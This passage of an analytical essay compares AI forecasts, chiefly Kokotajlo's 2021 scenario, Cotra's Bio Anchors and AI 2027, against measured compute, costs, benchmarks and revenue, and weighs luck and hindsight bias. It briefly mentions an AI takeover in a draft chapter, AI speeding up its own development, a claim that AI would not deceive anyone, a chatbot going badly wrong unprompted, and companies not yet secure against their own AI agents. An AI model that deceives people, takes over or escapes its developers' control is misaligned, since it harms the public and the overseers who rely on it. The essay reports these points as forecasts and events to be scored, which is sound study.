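| | Gain from algorithms | Gain from cheaper computation | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2.7 to 5.7 | 4 | 11 to 23 |
| 2021 scenario | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Measured | about 240 | 4 to 10 | about 1,100 to 2,500 |

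By these measurements, the model that cost $10 million in the story should cost less than $1 million. Under Cotra's assumptions, it would cost between $43 million and $93 million. Kokotajlo's figure was closer, but still at least ten times too high.

Nearly all of the error is in the forecasts of algorithmic progress. On the price of computation, Cotra's factor is at the bottom of the measured range and Kokotajlo's is at the top, so neither clearly did better. On algorithms, Kokotajlo's forecast of a tenfold gain is equivalent to 58% a year, compared with 22% to 41% for Cotra and a measured 200%. On a logarithmic scale, his forecast was 15% to 30% of the way from hers to the measured rate. Measurements of algorithmic progress are uncertain, but even a doubling each year would have produced a 32-fold gain over the period, about three times his forecast.

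Kokotajlo made a smaller version of Cotra's mistake because he started from her figure of a halving every two years, which she had slowed down from the 16-month halving time in the study of image classifiers. He corrected her rate by making it 50% faster, which gives a halving every 16 months. Whether or not he intended it, he had returned to the study's rate, which was far too slow for language models.

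### The largest training runs

The scenario and Bio Anchors also both forecast the size and cost of the largest training runs. Cotra's clearest near-term forecast is a $1 billion run in 2025. The 2024 entry comes from a smooth line between that figure and the runs of about $1 million known when she made the forecast. The line gives about $250 million for 2024, which would have bought 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at her prices.

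| | 2021 scenario | Cotra | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run in 2024 | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP among released models; at least 3.5 × 10²⁶ counting Grok 3 |
| Largest run in 2025 | no FLOP figure; "trillions of parameters" | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
| Cost of the largest run | hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023 | $1 billion in 2025 | about $400 million for GPT-4.5, released in early 2025 |
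| Spending over time | slightly below Cotra's | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every two years | cost of leading runs up about 3.5 times a year since 2020 |

The scenario's most admired number, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 2024, is within a factor of two of the line through Cotra's forecast, so a reader could have come close to it by extending her projections alone. Kokotajlo added the shape of the growth. He expected a jump to runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023 and then a pause, while the smooth line gives only about $60 million for 2023. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced that December, fits his version better. By 2025 Cotra's figure was almost exactly right, and the scenario had no equally precise figure.

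Kokotajlo was right that companies would spend less on a single run than Cotra expected. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million, well under half her figure of $1 billion. But the largest run of 2025 used about as many FLOP as she had projected, which suggests that computation got cheaper faster than she assumed, offsetting the smaller budget. If her figure is meant to cover everything a developer spends on computation, it looks too low, since OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024.

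Both forecasts look much better than those of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. According to a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Going by the estimated cost of GPT-4.5, OpenAI had passed the 2050 figure by early 2025. Kokotajlo had studied Cotra's projections, so his accuracy on cost is partly due to her work.

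The two forecasts are even closer when the size of the largest run is combined with the gain from algorithms. Cotra's 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with algorithms 5.7 times better, equals about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. The scenario's models grow from half a trillion parameters in 2023 to "trillions" in 2025, at least a fourfold increase. If developers trained each parameter as much as before, the largest run would take at least 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the tenfold gain in algorithms again gives about 2 × 10²⁷. The measured figure is about 10²⁹, about fifty times higher.

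Kokotajlo and Cotra expected roughly the same effective compute by 2025, and both estimates were far too low. They disagreed about what AI could do with that much compute. Bio Anchors doesn't describe AI at 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and only gives a low probability that it would be transformative. Kokotajlo expected that amount to make capable agents possible. Capable agents arrived about when he said, but with about fifty times more effective compute. If the measurements are right, he overestimated what a given amount of compute could do and underestimated how much there would be. The errors did not cancel completely, since AI in 2026 solved open problems in mathematics, which his story never mentions.

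### What only one of them forecast

Outside these few quantities the two forecasts hardly meet. Only the scenario covered:

- which products people would use, and how many people would use them
- whether revenue would pay for training
- how developers would get more out of a model once they had trained it
- trade restrictions on chips, and the supply of new factories
- propaganda, censorship and what chatbots would say about themselves

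Only Bio Anchors gave a probability for each year, an estimate of how much computation would be enough, and a limit on what a developer could eventually spend. Most of its estimates concern the decades after 2026, when the published scenario ends.

Cotra's model assumed that spending would rise quickly, but it lacked Kokotajlo's explanation of how companies could afford the early part of that rise. His scenario predicted that customers would repay the cost of training within about a year. Had he been wrong, Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 would have been much less likely to come close to actual spending.

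### The arrival date the scenario left out

The scenario's arrival date has to come from a comment Kokotajlo wrote soon after ChatGPT's release. In it, he reported the 2029 median and said that his unfinished 2027 chapter included an AI takeover. AI also begins to speed up its own development in that draft, and he thought the story would probably have reached a singularity in about 2028 or 2029. He left the chapter unfinished because he found a takeover confusing to write about and wanted to put the rest online first.

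The takeover in the draft happens two years before his median, but the two dates don't necessarily conflict. An author who writes the most likely next step each year produces something close to the most likely path, and when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year comes before its median.

Kokotajlo had asked readers to examine the abilities of the 2026 AIs, but the first reader to reply to the comment skipped them and discussed the end of the story. The reader put the chance of Dyson swarms, vast fleets of solar collectors around the Sun, within eight years at one in a million. Kokotajlo asked for disagreements about events up to 2026 instead. The reader returned to nanobots, and the thread became a long argument about whether engineers could dismantle Mercury without melting their equipment. That exchange fits Kokotajlo's suspicion that people who expected much later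 dates had found the published chapters reasonable.

The 2029 median and the 2030 result from Cotra's spreadsheet both rest on his own recollection. They agree closely, and the essay from early 2021 shows that he already expected transformative AI well before Cotra did. But he published none of these as a dated forecast in 2021. His dates and Cotra's also may not refer to the same event. He thought forecasters should try to date the "point of no return", after which people can no longer change how things turn out, and he expected it within a few years of transformative AI.

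Neither the 2029 median nor the 2027 takeover can be scored in December 2026. If 2027 passes without a takeover, the draft chapter will have been wrong, but that will be almost no evidence against the median. The end of 2029 will be a better test, because a 2029 median gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by then, while Cotra's published model gave it about 8%. Its arrival by that date would favour Kokotajlo's forecast by about 6 to 1, and its absence would favour Cotra's by a little under 2 to 1.

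## Was the 2021 scenario's success luck, selection or hindsight?

Kokotajlo's scenario could have scored well for reasons other than skill. If many people wrote AI scenarios in 2021, readers may remember his only because it came true. He may also have been lucky. For example, two of his errors about compute partly cancelled out. Anyone who grades his claims today knows how things turned out, which makes it hard to judge what a well-informed person could have foreseen in August 2021.

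### Other AI scenarios of 2021 and 2022

When he posted the scenario, Kokotajlo wrote that he knew of no other trajectory that was as detailed and clearly more plausible. He quoted Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who wanted someone to write a history giving world GDP for every year until AI took off. Shlegeris said he couldn't write one himself, except for a ridiculously fast takeoff.

The workshop that produced the scenario must have produced others, but nobody outside can count them. AI Impacts ran two small workshops and published only a subset of the stories. It generally included a story if enough of it seemed plausible or evocative (*Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, 2021). The published collection could therefore be missing a draft that looked absurd in 2021 and later came true, as well as many that were wrong.

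Several other works from the period look like rivals to the 2021 scenario. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch wrote stories of AI disaster. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published the essay "Moore's Law for Everything". Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, wrote the book "AI 2041" with the novelist Chen Qiufan. Edouard Harris posted "AI takeoff story" on LessWrong, and Marius Hobbhahn followed with "The next decades might be wild". The largest group of scenarios came from a 2022 worldbuilding competition run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, which offered up to $100,000 in prizes for hopeful visions of 2045.

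| Work | Published | Dates it gives | What a grader can score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's stories | 2019 and 2021 | none | almost nothing |
| Critch's story | March 2021 | none | almost nothing |
| Altman's essay | March 2021 | within five years, within ten, later | a few claims |
| "AI 2041" | September 2021 | 2041 | very little |
| *AI takeoff story* | September 2021 | none directly | the order of events |
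| Future of Life Institute entries | 2022 | every year to 2045 | about 15 claims per entry |
| Hobbhahn's story | December 2022 | mostly by decade | a few claims, all made after ChatGPT |

Altman predicted that within five years computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice. Within ten they would do assembly-line work and maybe become companions, and in the decades after that they would make scientific discoveries. The first claim came true on time. Two others came true early, as people had AI companions within about two years and AI systems were finding new mathematics by 2025. Like Kokotajlo, Altman was too cautious about capabilities. But he made only a handful of claims, which is much easier to get right than several dozen, and he was partly describing what his own company meant to build.

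Harris's story is closer to Kokotajlo's. It assumes the scaling hypothesis, which is roughly that developers can make an AI smarter just by making it bigger. Google releases a model that writes simple business software from a description in plain English, and later versions of OpenAI's programming model Codex lead to a system that ends the world. Harris was right to centre the story on programming, which Kokotajlo hardly mentioned. But when Kokotajlo asked him for dates, Harris replied that he had left them out on purpose because he had no strong view on them. Kokotajlo also noticed that the final Codex model cost only about $1 billion to train, which, by Cotra's projections, put the end of the world before 2025. Harris agreed that this was a major error and raised the figure to more than $10 billion.

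The contest entries are the best source of dated claims. The Future of Life Institute asked each team for a timeline with at least two events and one data point for every year from 2022 to 2045, and 144 teams entered. If every team complied, the entries contain more than 2,000 dated claims about the years up to 2026, and nobody appears to have graded them.

They make a poor control group, however. The rules made teams write backwards from a fixed ending, which Kokotajlo had tried to avoid. By 2045, AGI had to have existed for at least five years, with no major war and a bright future. The organisers stated that "worldbuilding is not prediction" and did not limit contestants to the most probable futures. Wagner's *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K worldbuilding* compares one finalist to a UN report and recommends another for its symbiotic fungus, which lives in people's bodies and improves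 their health.

One entry shows how selection can work within a single text. *A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022), which the futurist David Wood submitted under his blogging name on 11 April 2022, includes in its first year the collapse of a major stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to hold a fixed value, with much wider damage than people generally expected. TerraUSD collapsed the following month, causing several crypto lenders to fail. Wood also expected deadlock from the American midterm elections, which did divide Congress between the parties.

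Almost nothing else in the entry up to 2025 came true, so quoting only the stablecoin line would greatly overstate dw2's accuracy. In the scenario, AI-driven fake news provokes riots that kill more than 10,000 people in 2023, and the G7 becomes a group of 16 democracies. In 2024, South Korea starts a trial of a nationwide basic income, and an offshoot of ISIS releases an engineered virus. In 2025, floods and storms kill tens of thousands of people in both North America and Europe.

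The riots also show how widely people shared Kokotajlo's worst forecast. One reader replied to the 2021 workshop announcement by describing a future in which AI produces convincing ideologies on demand and society breaks up into small civil wars. Kokotajlo's propaganda chapters repeated a common fear in his circle, which probably made the fear seem better supported than it was.

### What the number of attempts changes

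If 20 people each write a scenario with an independent 5% chance of impressive success through luck alone, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If one did, readers would praise the lucky writer and forget the others.

The number of writers also changes how strongly a success supports scenario writing as a method. Suppose each writer has a 50% chance of an impressive result if the method works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. A success by the only person who tried would favour the method by 10 to 1. At least one success among 20 writers would favour it by only about 1.6 to 1, because one would be likely even if the method didn't work. Exactly one success among the 20 would be strong evidence against the method, since about ten would be expected if it worked.

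Kokotajlo's defence is that there weren't 20 comparable writers. Of the works in the table, only the contest entries give events year by year, but their authors weren't trying to predict. The half-hour list a reader posted under the scenario covers the same five years but is much shorter. Counting everyone who published a bold opinion about AI in 2021 gives a far larger number, although few of them made claims as specific as Kokotajlo's.

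The count should also include people who expected AI to progress faster than it did. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AGI to exist already, as had a few others he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said they were clearly outnumbered by people who had dismissed AGI as science fiction. He may be right, but they belong in the same group as forecasters who expected fast progress and got the pace right. Their misses make his success look somewhat more like luck within that group.

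Some evidence counts against the idea that readers noticed the scenario only after it had come true. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, more than twenty posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, which share many readers, linked to Kokotajlo's scenario, including two issues of a forecasting newsletter. Some of the comments were probably his own, but people in that community plainly knew the scenario while most of its claims were still unresolved.

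Selection clearly mattered for the larger audience that came later. When Kokotajlo and his collaborators published AI 2027 in 2025, Scott Alexander introduced it on Astral Codex Ten by recalling the earlier scenario and writing, "He got it all right." Alexander took this back in the next paragraph and listed exceptions. The collaborators were more careful and described the 2021 scenario as surprisingly successful, although it got many things wrong. Many people therefore first heard of the scenario as a reason to trust its author, and they would probably not have heard of it if it had failed.

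### Luck and the odds against a whole story

A story with ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, has only an 11% chance of coming true in full. Its author can still be a good forecaster, since about eight of the ten steps should be right. Graders score the claims one at a time because nearly every scenario writer would fail if judged on the whole story.

When a story is vivid, people tend to forget that adding an event to a prediction can't make it more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professionals at a forecasting conference how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The typical answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. Their typical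 answer was higher, at 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe.

Grading claims one at a time can overstate a forecaster's success. A grader who checks only whether assistants arrived in 2026 gives Kokotajlo full credit, although he had expected them to develop from a Diplomacy-playing AI. Claims that rest on the same insight also earn separate credit. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically called all the transitions from text predictors to text generators, chain of thought and agents. Anyone who saw in 2021 that developers would keep building on language models was much more likely to predict each of these.

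Luck could explain the result more easily if the claims depend on one another. Spicer marked 19 of the claims about 2022 to 2024 as clearly right and 7 as clearly wrong. If the claims were independent, an author who is right half the time would do at least this well about 1.4% of the time. If they overlapped so much that they carried only as much information as eight independent claims, the same author would get at least six of the eight right about 14% of the time. Luck is an unlikely explanation in the first case but quite possible in the second, and nobody has measured how closely the claims depend on one another.

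Kokotajlo attributed the exact years to luck. That applies only to the years he got right, because the Diplomacy program and the chip controls came years before he expected. He was right, or nearly right, about when popular chatbots, models that reason at length and assistants would arrive. If he had known only their order, and each was equally likely to arrive in the predicted year, a year earlier or a year later, the chance of placing all three correctly would have been 1 in 27. But anyone who gets the general pace right will also get most of the dates right, so he needed one fairly lucky guess about pace, with odds nearer 1 in 3.

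Kokotajlo was right mostly about what developers would do next with language models, the subject he followed most closely, and wrong mostly about politics. This pattern is some evidence of skill, because a writer who was merely lucky would probably have had successes and failures across every subject. It is weaker evidence if technology was easier to predict than politics in those years.

### How knowing the outcome changes judgment

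Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on it in 1975. He had people read a short passage about a little-known war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. On average, people who weren't told the result gave a British victory 34%, while people told that the British had won gave it 57%. People told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% from people who weren't told the result.

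In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they had not known the result, and they still overestimated what they would have known. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various results. The students later tried to recall their estimates. Most remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they thought had happened.

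These results cast doubt on a test that Kokotajlo suggested. He told Collier that, before dismissing a new scenario as science fiction, people should think how crazy the 2021 one would have seemed to them in 2021. The question is sensible, but Fischhoff's participants couldn't accurately answer one almost exactly like it.

Hindsight bias may have lowered the scenario's score, because it makes correct forecasts look easier than they were. Spicer graded difficulty in February 2025, when chatbots were already widely used. According to *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, he multiplied correctness by difficulty to get a "smartness" score from 0 to 10. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37, and Isaac Asimov, whom the consultancy Arb Research had graded, averaged 2.50.

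Dividing average smartness by average correctness gives the typical difficulty of the claims that earned credit, about 2.4 for Kokotajlo and 3.0 for Asimov. On Spicer's scale, 2 means that experts already agreed, so in his view much of Kokotajlo's credit came from claims that were only moderately hard. They may have been only moderately hard in 2021, or they may just have looked that way after ChatGPT. Spicer also gave every claim he marked as wrong a difficulty of at least 3. Hindsight bias would produce this pattern, because failed forecasts look far-fetched afterwards, but so would hard claims failing more often.

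Vague claims favour Kokotajlo because graders can read them in whichever sense came true. A grader in 2025 who reads "The hype is building" in the 2022 chapter thinks of ChatGPT and marks it right. But worldwide private investment in AI fell by about a quarter in 2022, the first drop in a decade according to Stanford's AI Index. Someone who had decided in 2021 to measure hype by investment would have had to mark the claim wrong.

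Reading a detailed story can also change people's judgment before they know any outcome. In his 2005 book "Expert Political Judgment", the psychologist Philip Tetlock described asking specialists to think through scenarios for the future of Japan and of Canada, including ways Quebec might leave. As they broke the possibilities into detailed stories, they raised the probability of one after another, until the total was well over 100%. The effect was larger among "foxes", who draw on many ideas and otherwise forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea.

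Kokotajlo thought that writing out a possibility could make it seem more or less plausible, but Tetlock's experiments suggest that it usually makes it seem more plausible. A grader who has just read a coherent account of how chatbots lead to assistants is therefore likely to find each step natural and underestimate how hard it was to foresee. The experiments are not evidence against Kokotajlo's accuracy, since he attached no probabilities to his steps.

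### What readers thought in August 2021

Comments from the time are free of hindsight, but only a few useful ones survive. Kokotajlo posted a copy of *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* on the Effective Altruism Forum the day after the original (kokotajlod, 2021). JP Addison left the only comment, calling it great and especially liking the discussion of propaganda, "which feels like an important model". Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new work on AI safety, also singled out the use of AI for persuasion, propaganda and censorship when it covered the scenario on 13 August.

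Katja Grace, who had organised the workshop with Kokotajlo, thought he had gone too far on the same subject when he wrote that most of America gets its news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit. She pointed out that many Americans over 40 rely on television, radio and print, and he added a note saying he had probably exaggerated.

These readers noticed the part of the scenario that proved least accurate. None of them remarked on the predictions people now find most impressive, the notes-to-self and the revenue that would repay the cost of training. Three reactions are too few to tell whether the readers thought the technical steps were obvious or didn't know enough to see that they were bold.

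Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, told Kokotajlo in 2025 that the 2021 scenario seemed remarkably prescient, especially about the limits of language models, while *AI 2027* seemed ordinary by comparison. But Ruthenis had barely known how deep learning worked in 2021, and asked whether someone who followed the field closely then would have found the earlier scenario just as ordinary.

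Kokotajlo's answer was partly yes. He remembered that the predictions had seemed less wild to insiders than to everyone else, and that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him the post seemed about right. He guessed that two thirds of the difference Ruthenis saw came from how much Ruthenis had learned since 2021, and the other third from *AI 2027* itself, which had lost its wilder ideas because it had several authors and more scrutiny.

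This account relies on memories of opinions that later proved correct, a kind of memory that Fischhoff and Beyth found unreliable. People who thought the story silly may also have kept quiet. If the memory is accurate, though, Kokotajlo would have been reporting the view of a small group who understood language models, and his skill lay in knowing whom to listen to, adding dates and writing it all down. Ruthenis asked whether his advantage had been unusually good prediction, or attention to the right things when few others were looking at them, and someone in the thread replied that such attention is how people make unusually good predictions.

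The group must have been small, because other informed people foresaw much less. In March 2021 Import AI (2021), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, called the MATH benchmark "unbelievably difficult", fifteen months before Google's Minerva solved half of it. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had an extra year of evidence but still expected far cheaper training runs than Kokotajlo did. Forecasts on that scale were not common knowledge, whatever insiders told him in private.

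### A fairer test

A grader could remove much of the doubt by listing every claim in the scenario before checking any outcomes. The list would include negative claims, such as the claim that AI would not cleverly deceive anyone in 2024, and give each one a date, a measure and a data source. The grader would replace a vague claim like "The hype is building" with something like "private investment in AI rises in 2022", or drop it.

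Someone else would then estimate how likely each claim looked in August 2021, using only documents from before that date, such as the March 2021 newsletter, Metaculus forecasts and the papers that introduced each benchmark. These estimates could replace the difficulty grades. If forecasters of the time would have given a claim a 20% chance, the author gains 0.8 points if it comes true and loses 0.2 if it doesn't. Someone who knows no more than those forecasters will average zero in the long run, however bold the claims. A correct claim at 95% scores only 0.05 points, so ten of them score less than one correct claim at 20%.

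The graders could also practise imagining other outcomes. When Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to think through in detail how the Cuban missile crisis might have ended in war, the experts came to see war as more likely and the peaceful ending as less inevitable. A grader who first wrote out a 2023 in which ChatGPT flopped might judge the chatbot forecast more fairly. The method can make alternatives seem too likely, as the exercise on Canada did, so it works better as a check on documents from 2021 than as a replacement for them.

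Several people should grade each claim separately, and at least one of them should doubt the scenario's worth. Claims with a common cause should count as one group. The same graders should apply the same rules to Altman's essay, the reader's half-hour list and a random sample of the contest entries, so that Kokotajlo's score can be compared with the scores of other texts.

Grading so many texts by hand would take a long time, which is one reason to automate it, but o3-mini fell well short when Spicer tested it in early 2025 for *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*. He split the scenario into short pieces, asked the model to list the predictions in each, and then asked it again for any it had missed. He had found 33 predictions himself, while the model found 29, of which he accepted 23 as valid. These included two he had overlooked. One was about 2022 but appears in the chapter on 2024,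 where Kokotajlo writes that the first major use of AI persuasion was to reduce vaccine hesitancy.

The model also made mistakes that would distort a score. It merged the size, cost and duration of the 2023 training runs into one prediction, although Kokotajlo was right about the cost and wrong about the duration. It gave a claim about China and Taiwan a 2030 deadline that is not in the text, and it graded a prediction about 2030 as though that year had passed. It missed the claims that models writing notes to themselves would drift into gibberish and that bureaucracies would be unreliable. These claims are among the most informative in the scenario because they are about what AI would fail to do.

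The model's grades were no better. Its knowledge ended in October 2023, so Spicer used only its grades for 2022 and 2023. On average, they differed from his by 0.75 on correctness and 0.83 on difficulty. Spicer had marked 12 of the 19 claims for those years fully right, 5 partly right and 2 wrong. Marking every claim fully right would have differed from his correctness grades by an average of only 0.47.

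Spicer found the model's explanations generally convincing and thought that it mostly lacked facts. He hoped that web search and averaging several models would cut the gap on correctness to about 0.2. Scoring correctness this way now looks feasible, because today's models are far more capable than o3-mini and can search well. Search would not help with difficulty, because a model with access to the outcome may well show the same hindsight bias as a person. Researchers could instead train a modern model only on text from before August 2021 and have it estimate how likely each claim was, which would supply the forecasts that nobody collected at the time.

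## Have forecasts of the same kind worked since?

If Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast succeeded by luck, a second attempt would probably do worse. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a second scenario that opens in mid-2025 and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, during 2027. Its boldest claims can't be checked yet, but its chapters on 2025 and most of 2026 can now be compared with events.

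### A second story, with numbers attached

The five authors wrote forward in time, as Kokotajlo had in 2021, and when they reached an ending they scrapped the draft and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a developing crisis, and collected comments from more than 100 people. Unlike the 2021 scenario, the new one came with research supplements, including a numerical model of when AI would automate programming. The scenario contains dated figures for revenue, benchmark scores and computing power.

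The title of AI 2027 misled many readers. At publication, its five authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later, so they thought it more likely than not that events would run slower than the story. One of them, Scott Alexander, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the team had no illusions about being as lucky as last time.

### How the authors graded 2025

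In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story's 2025 chapters with what actually happened. For each numerical prediction they estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means on schedule and 2 means twice as fast. If the story puts an event two months after its start and it really takes four, the pace is 0.5.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
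| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Rivals' distance behind the leader | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The combined pace was about 65%, which the AI Futures Project calculated by averaging within each category first. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The project sensibly chose to average by category, which lowered its own score, because its authors are most uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power.

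One of the gradings exposed a mistake in the supplements. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the longest programming task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Progress on this "time horizon" was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical fast run of the 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the published graph, which contained an error.

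Lifland and Kokotajlo found most of the story's descriptive claims on pace too. Companies advertised agents that book things for people, few people used them, and coding agents became a substantial business. Some of these claims were easy to get right, as Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged about a passage on how companies train models, which was already true when they published it. They also listed a possible counterexample to the story's claim that chatbots would no longer go as badly wrong unprompted as they had in 2023 and 2024, because xAI's Grok later started calling itself MechaHitler.

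### A dispute over the most important number

The lowest grade was for AI's contribution to AI research, which the forecasters call uplift. An uplift of 2 means a company does its software research twice as fast as it would without AI. An article on the blog Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast and that the forecasters themselves estimated its pace at only 17%.

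Kokotajlo replied that the figure was harsh. The team had since decided that uplift in early 2025 was lower than they had thought when they wrote the story. The line was rising about as steeply as they had expected, but it was lower throughout. Lifland added that nobody can observe uplift directly, so both values being compared are educated guesses.

The reply explains the number but doesn't remove the problem. Everything that happens in the 2027 chapters depends on AI speeding up its own development, and the authors had misjudged how much AI was already doing so when they wrote. METR's randomised trial of AI tools from early 2025 had found that experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use them.

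### The 2026 chapters

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of how fast real events were moving to about 75% of the story's pace. In August, it put the figure at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. At 75%, sixteen months of real time cover twelve months of the story, so events in August 2026 were about four months behind it.

The rise from 65% is partly due to changes in the list of predictions. In August the authors dropped the old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which removed the poor result on SWE-bench. They also began to estimate uplift separately for public and internal models. But some of the improvement is real, because AI companies' revenue had moved well ahead of the scenario. The worst remaining error was the forecast of how many Americans would name AI as an important problem. That number had barely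 risen in the survey the authors had chosen.

They also graded the descriptive claims about 2026. They called the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", "very on-point". The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. In the story the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority for computing power, and the authors thought they would have heard if this had happened. But Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the six months in the story, and the chapter's estimate that China had 12% of the world's AI computing power still seemed reasonable. In the story, the leading company had by then secured itself against criminal hackers and disloyal employees, but Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure even against their own AI agents.

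Company valuations had also caught up with the story. In February the authors had put their growth at 44% of the predicted pace, but in a later exchange on Second Thoughts, Lifland said they were about on trend. The story has the leading company worth $1 trillion in April 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both been valued slightly above that on secondary markets, where investors trade shares in private companies. The story's figure for December 2026 is $3 trillion.

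The 2021 scenario was mostly too slow on capabilities, while *AI 2027* has been somewhat too fast. Both did well on technology and business and worse on governments, which fits Nardo's argument about forecasters' skills.

### What an outside count adds

*AI 2027 tracker* (2026), by a writer with no connection to the scenario's authors, followed 53 predictions from *AI 2027* for a year. By April 2026 it had marked 14 confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 emerging and 9 not yet testable. It counts the first three groups together, for a total of 27 of 53, or 51%.

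The categories are generous. The same post says most of the predictions about capabilities are running late, yet it marks only four of the 53 as behind, so some late ones must be in a more favorable category. The tracker uses the authors' own grading as a reference point, and AI agents gather its evidence. Its most useful observation is that dangers arrived before the general abilities that were supposed to produce them. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws by itself, which doesn't happen in the story until early 2027.

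Some readers of *Second Thoughts* doubted that any of this bears on the main claim. One described *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which things go on fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. Accuracy about the first doesn't imply accuracy about the second. The article itself said that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slow, complicated change predict much the same things until very strong AI arrives. Lifland disagreed, and expected that anyone who looked carefully would find plenty of evidence earlier. Rapid growth in uplift would be such evidence, which is another reason the poor measurements of uplift matter.

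### The 2025 forecasting survey

No competing forecast used the same format as *AI 2027*, but many people made dated predictions over the same period. The largest set comes from a survey by AI Digest, a site Lifland co-founded. At the turn of 2025, it asked 421 people to predict how far AI would have advanced by December. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the organisers.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
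|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 matches a strong expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
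| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The starting levels include o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. The forecasts were far better than professional forecasters' predictions for the benchmarks of 2022. The respondents followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their revenue forecasts were too low, though. The survey had given them an outdated baseline, but even threefold annual growth, the highest rate that many of them mentioned, would have produced only about $19 billion from the correct baseline of $6.4 billion.

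Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so the benchmark scores can't show which group is right about the longer run. The Forecasting Research Institute had the same problem in its tournament.

The survey is also a fairly direct check on Kokotajlo's skill, since everyone answered the same questions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he came 41st of 413, and 8th of the 138 who had answered before o3. His co-author Thomas Larsen came 16th. Kokotajlo did clearly better than most of a well-informed group, but he wasn't an outlier.

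### The modeller's informal forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, who built Bio Anchors, came third in the same survey. She answered on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 was announced, so her timing gave her no advantage over Kokotajlo. One survey of eleven questions is too small to rank two good forecasters, but her result makes it hard to attribute the difference between the 2021 scenario and the 2050 forecast to Kokotajlo having better judgment about AI.

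Cotra reviewed her answers in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and much too low on revenue, which she had put at $17 billion. She then made forecasts for the end of 2026:

- METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate would reach 24 hours, up from just under five.
- OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $110 billion.
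- AI would probably manage five tasks, at about 80% each, such as finishing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.
- AI would probably not manage five harder ones, at about 20% each, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests and writing a publishable paper for a top mathematics journal.

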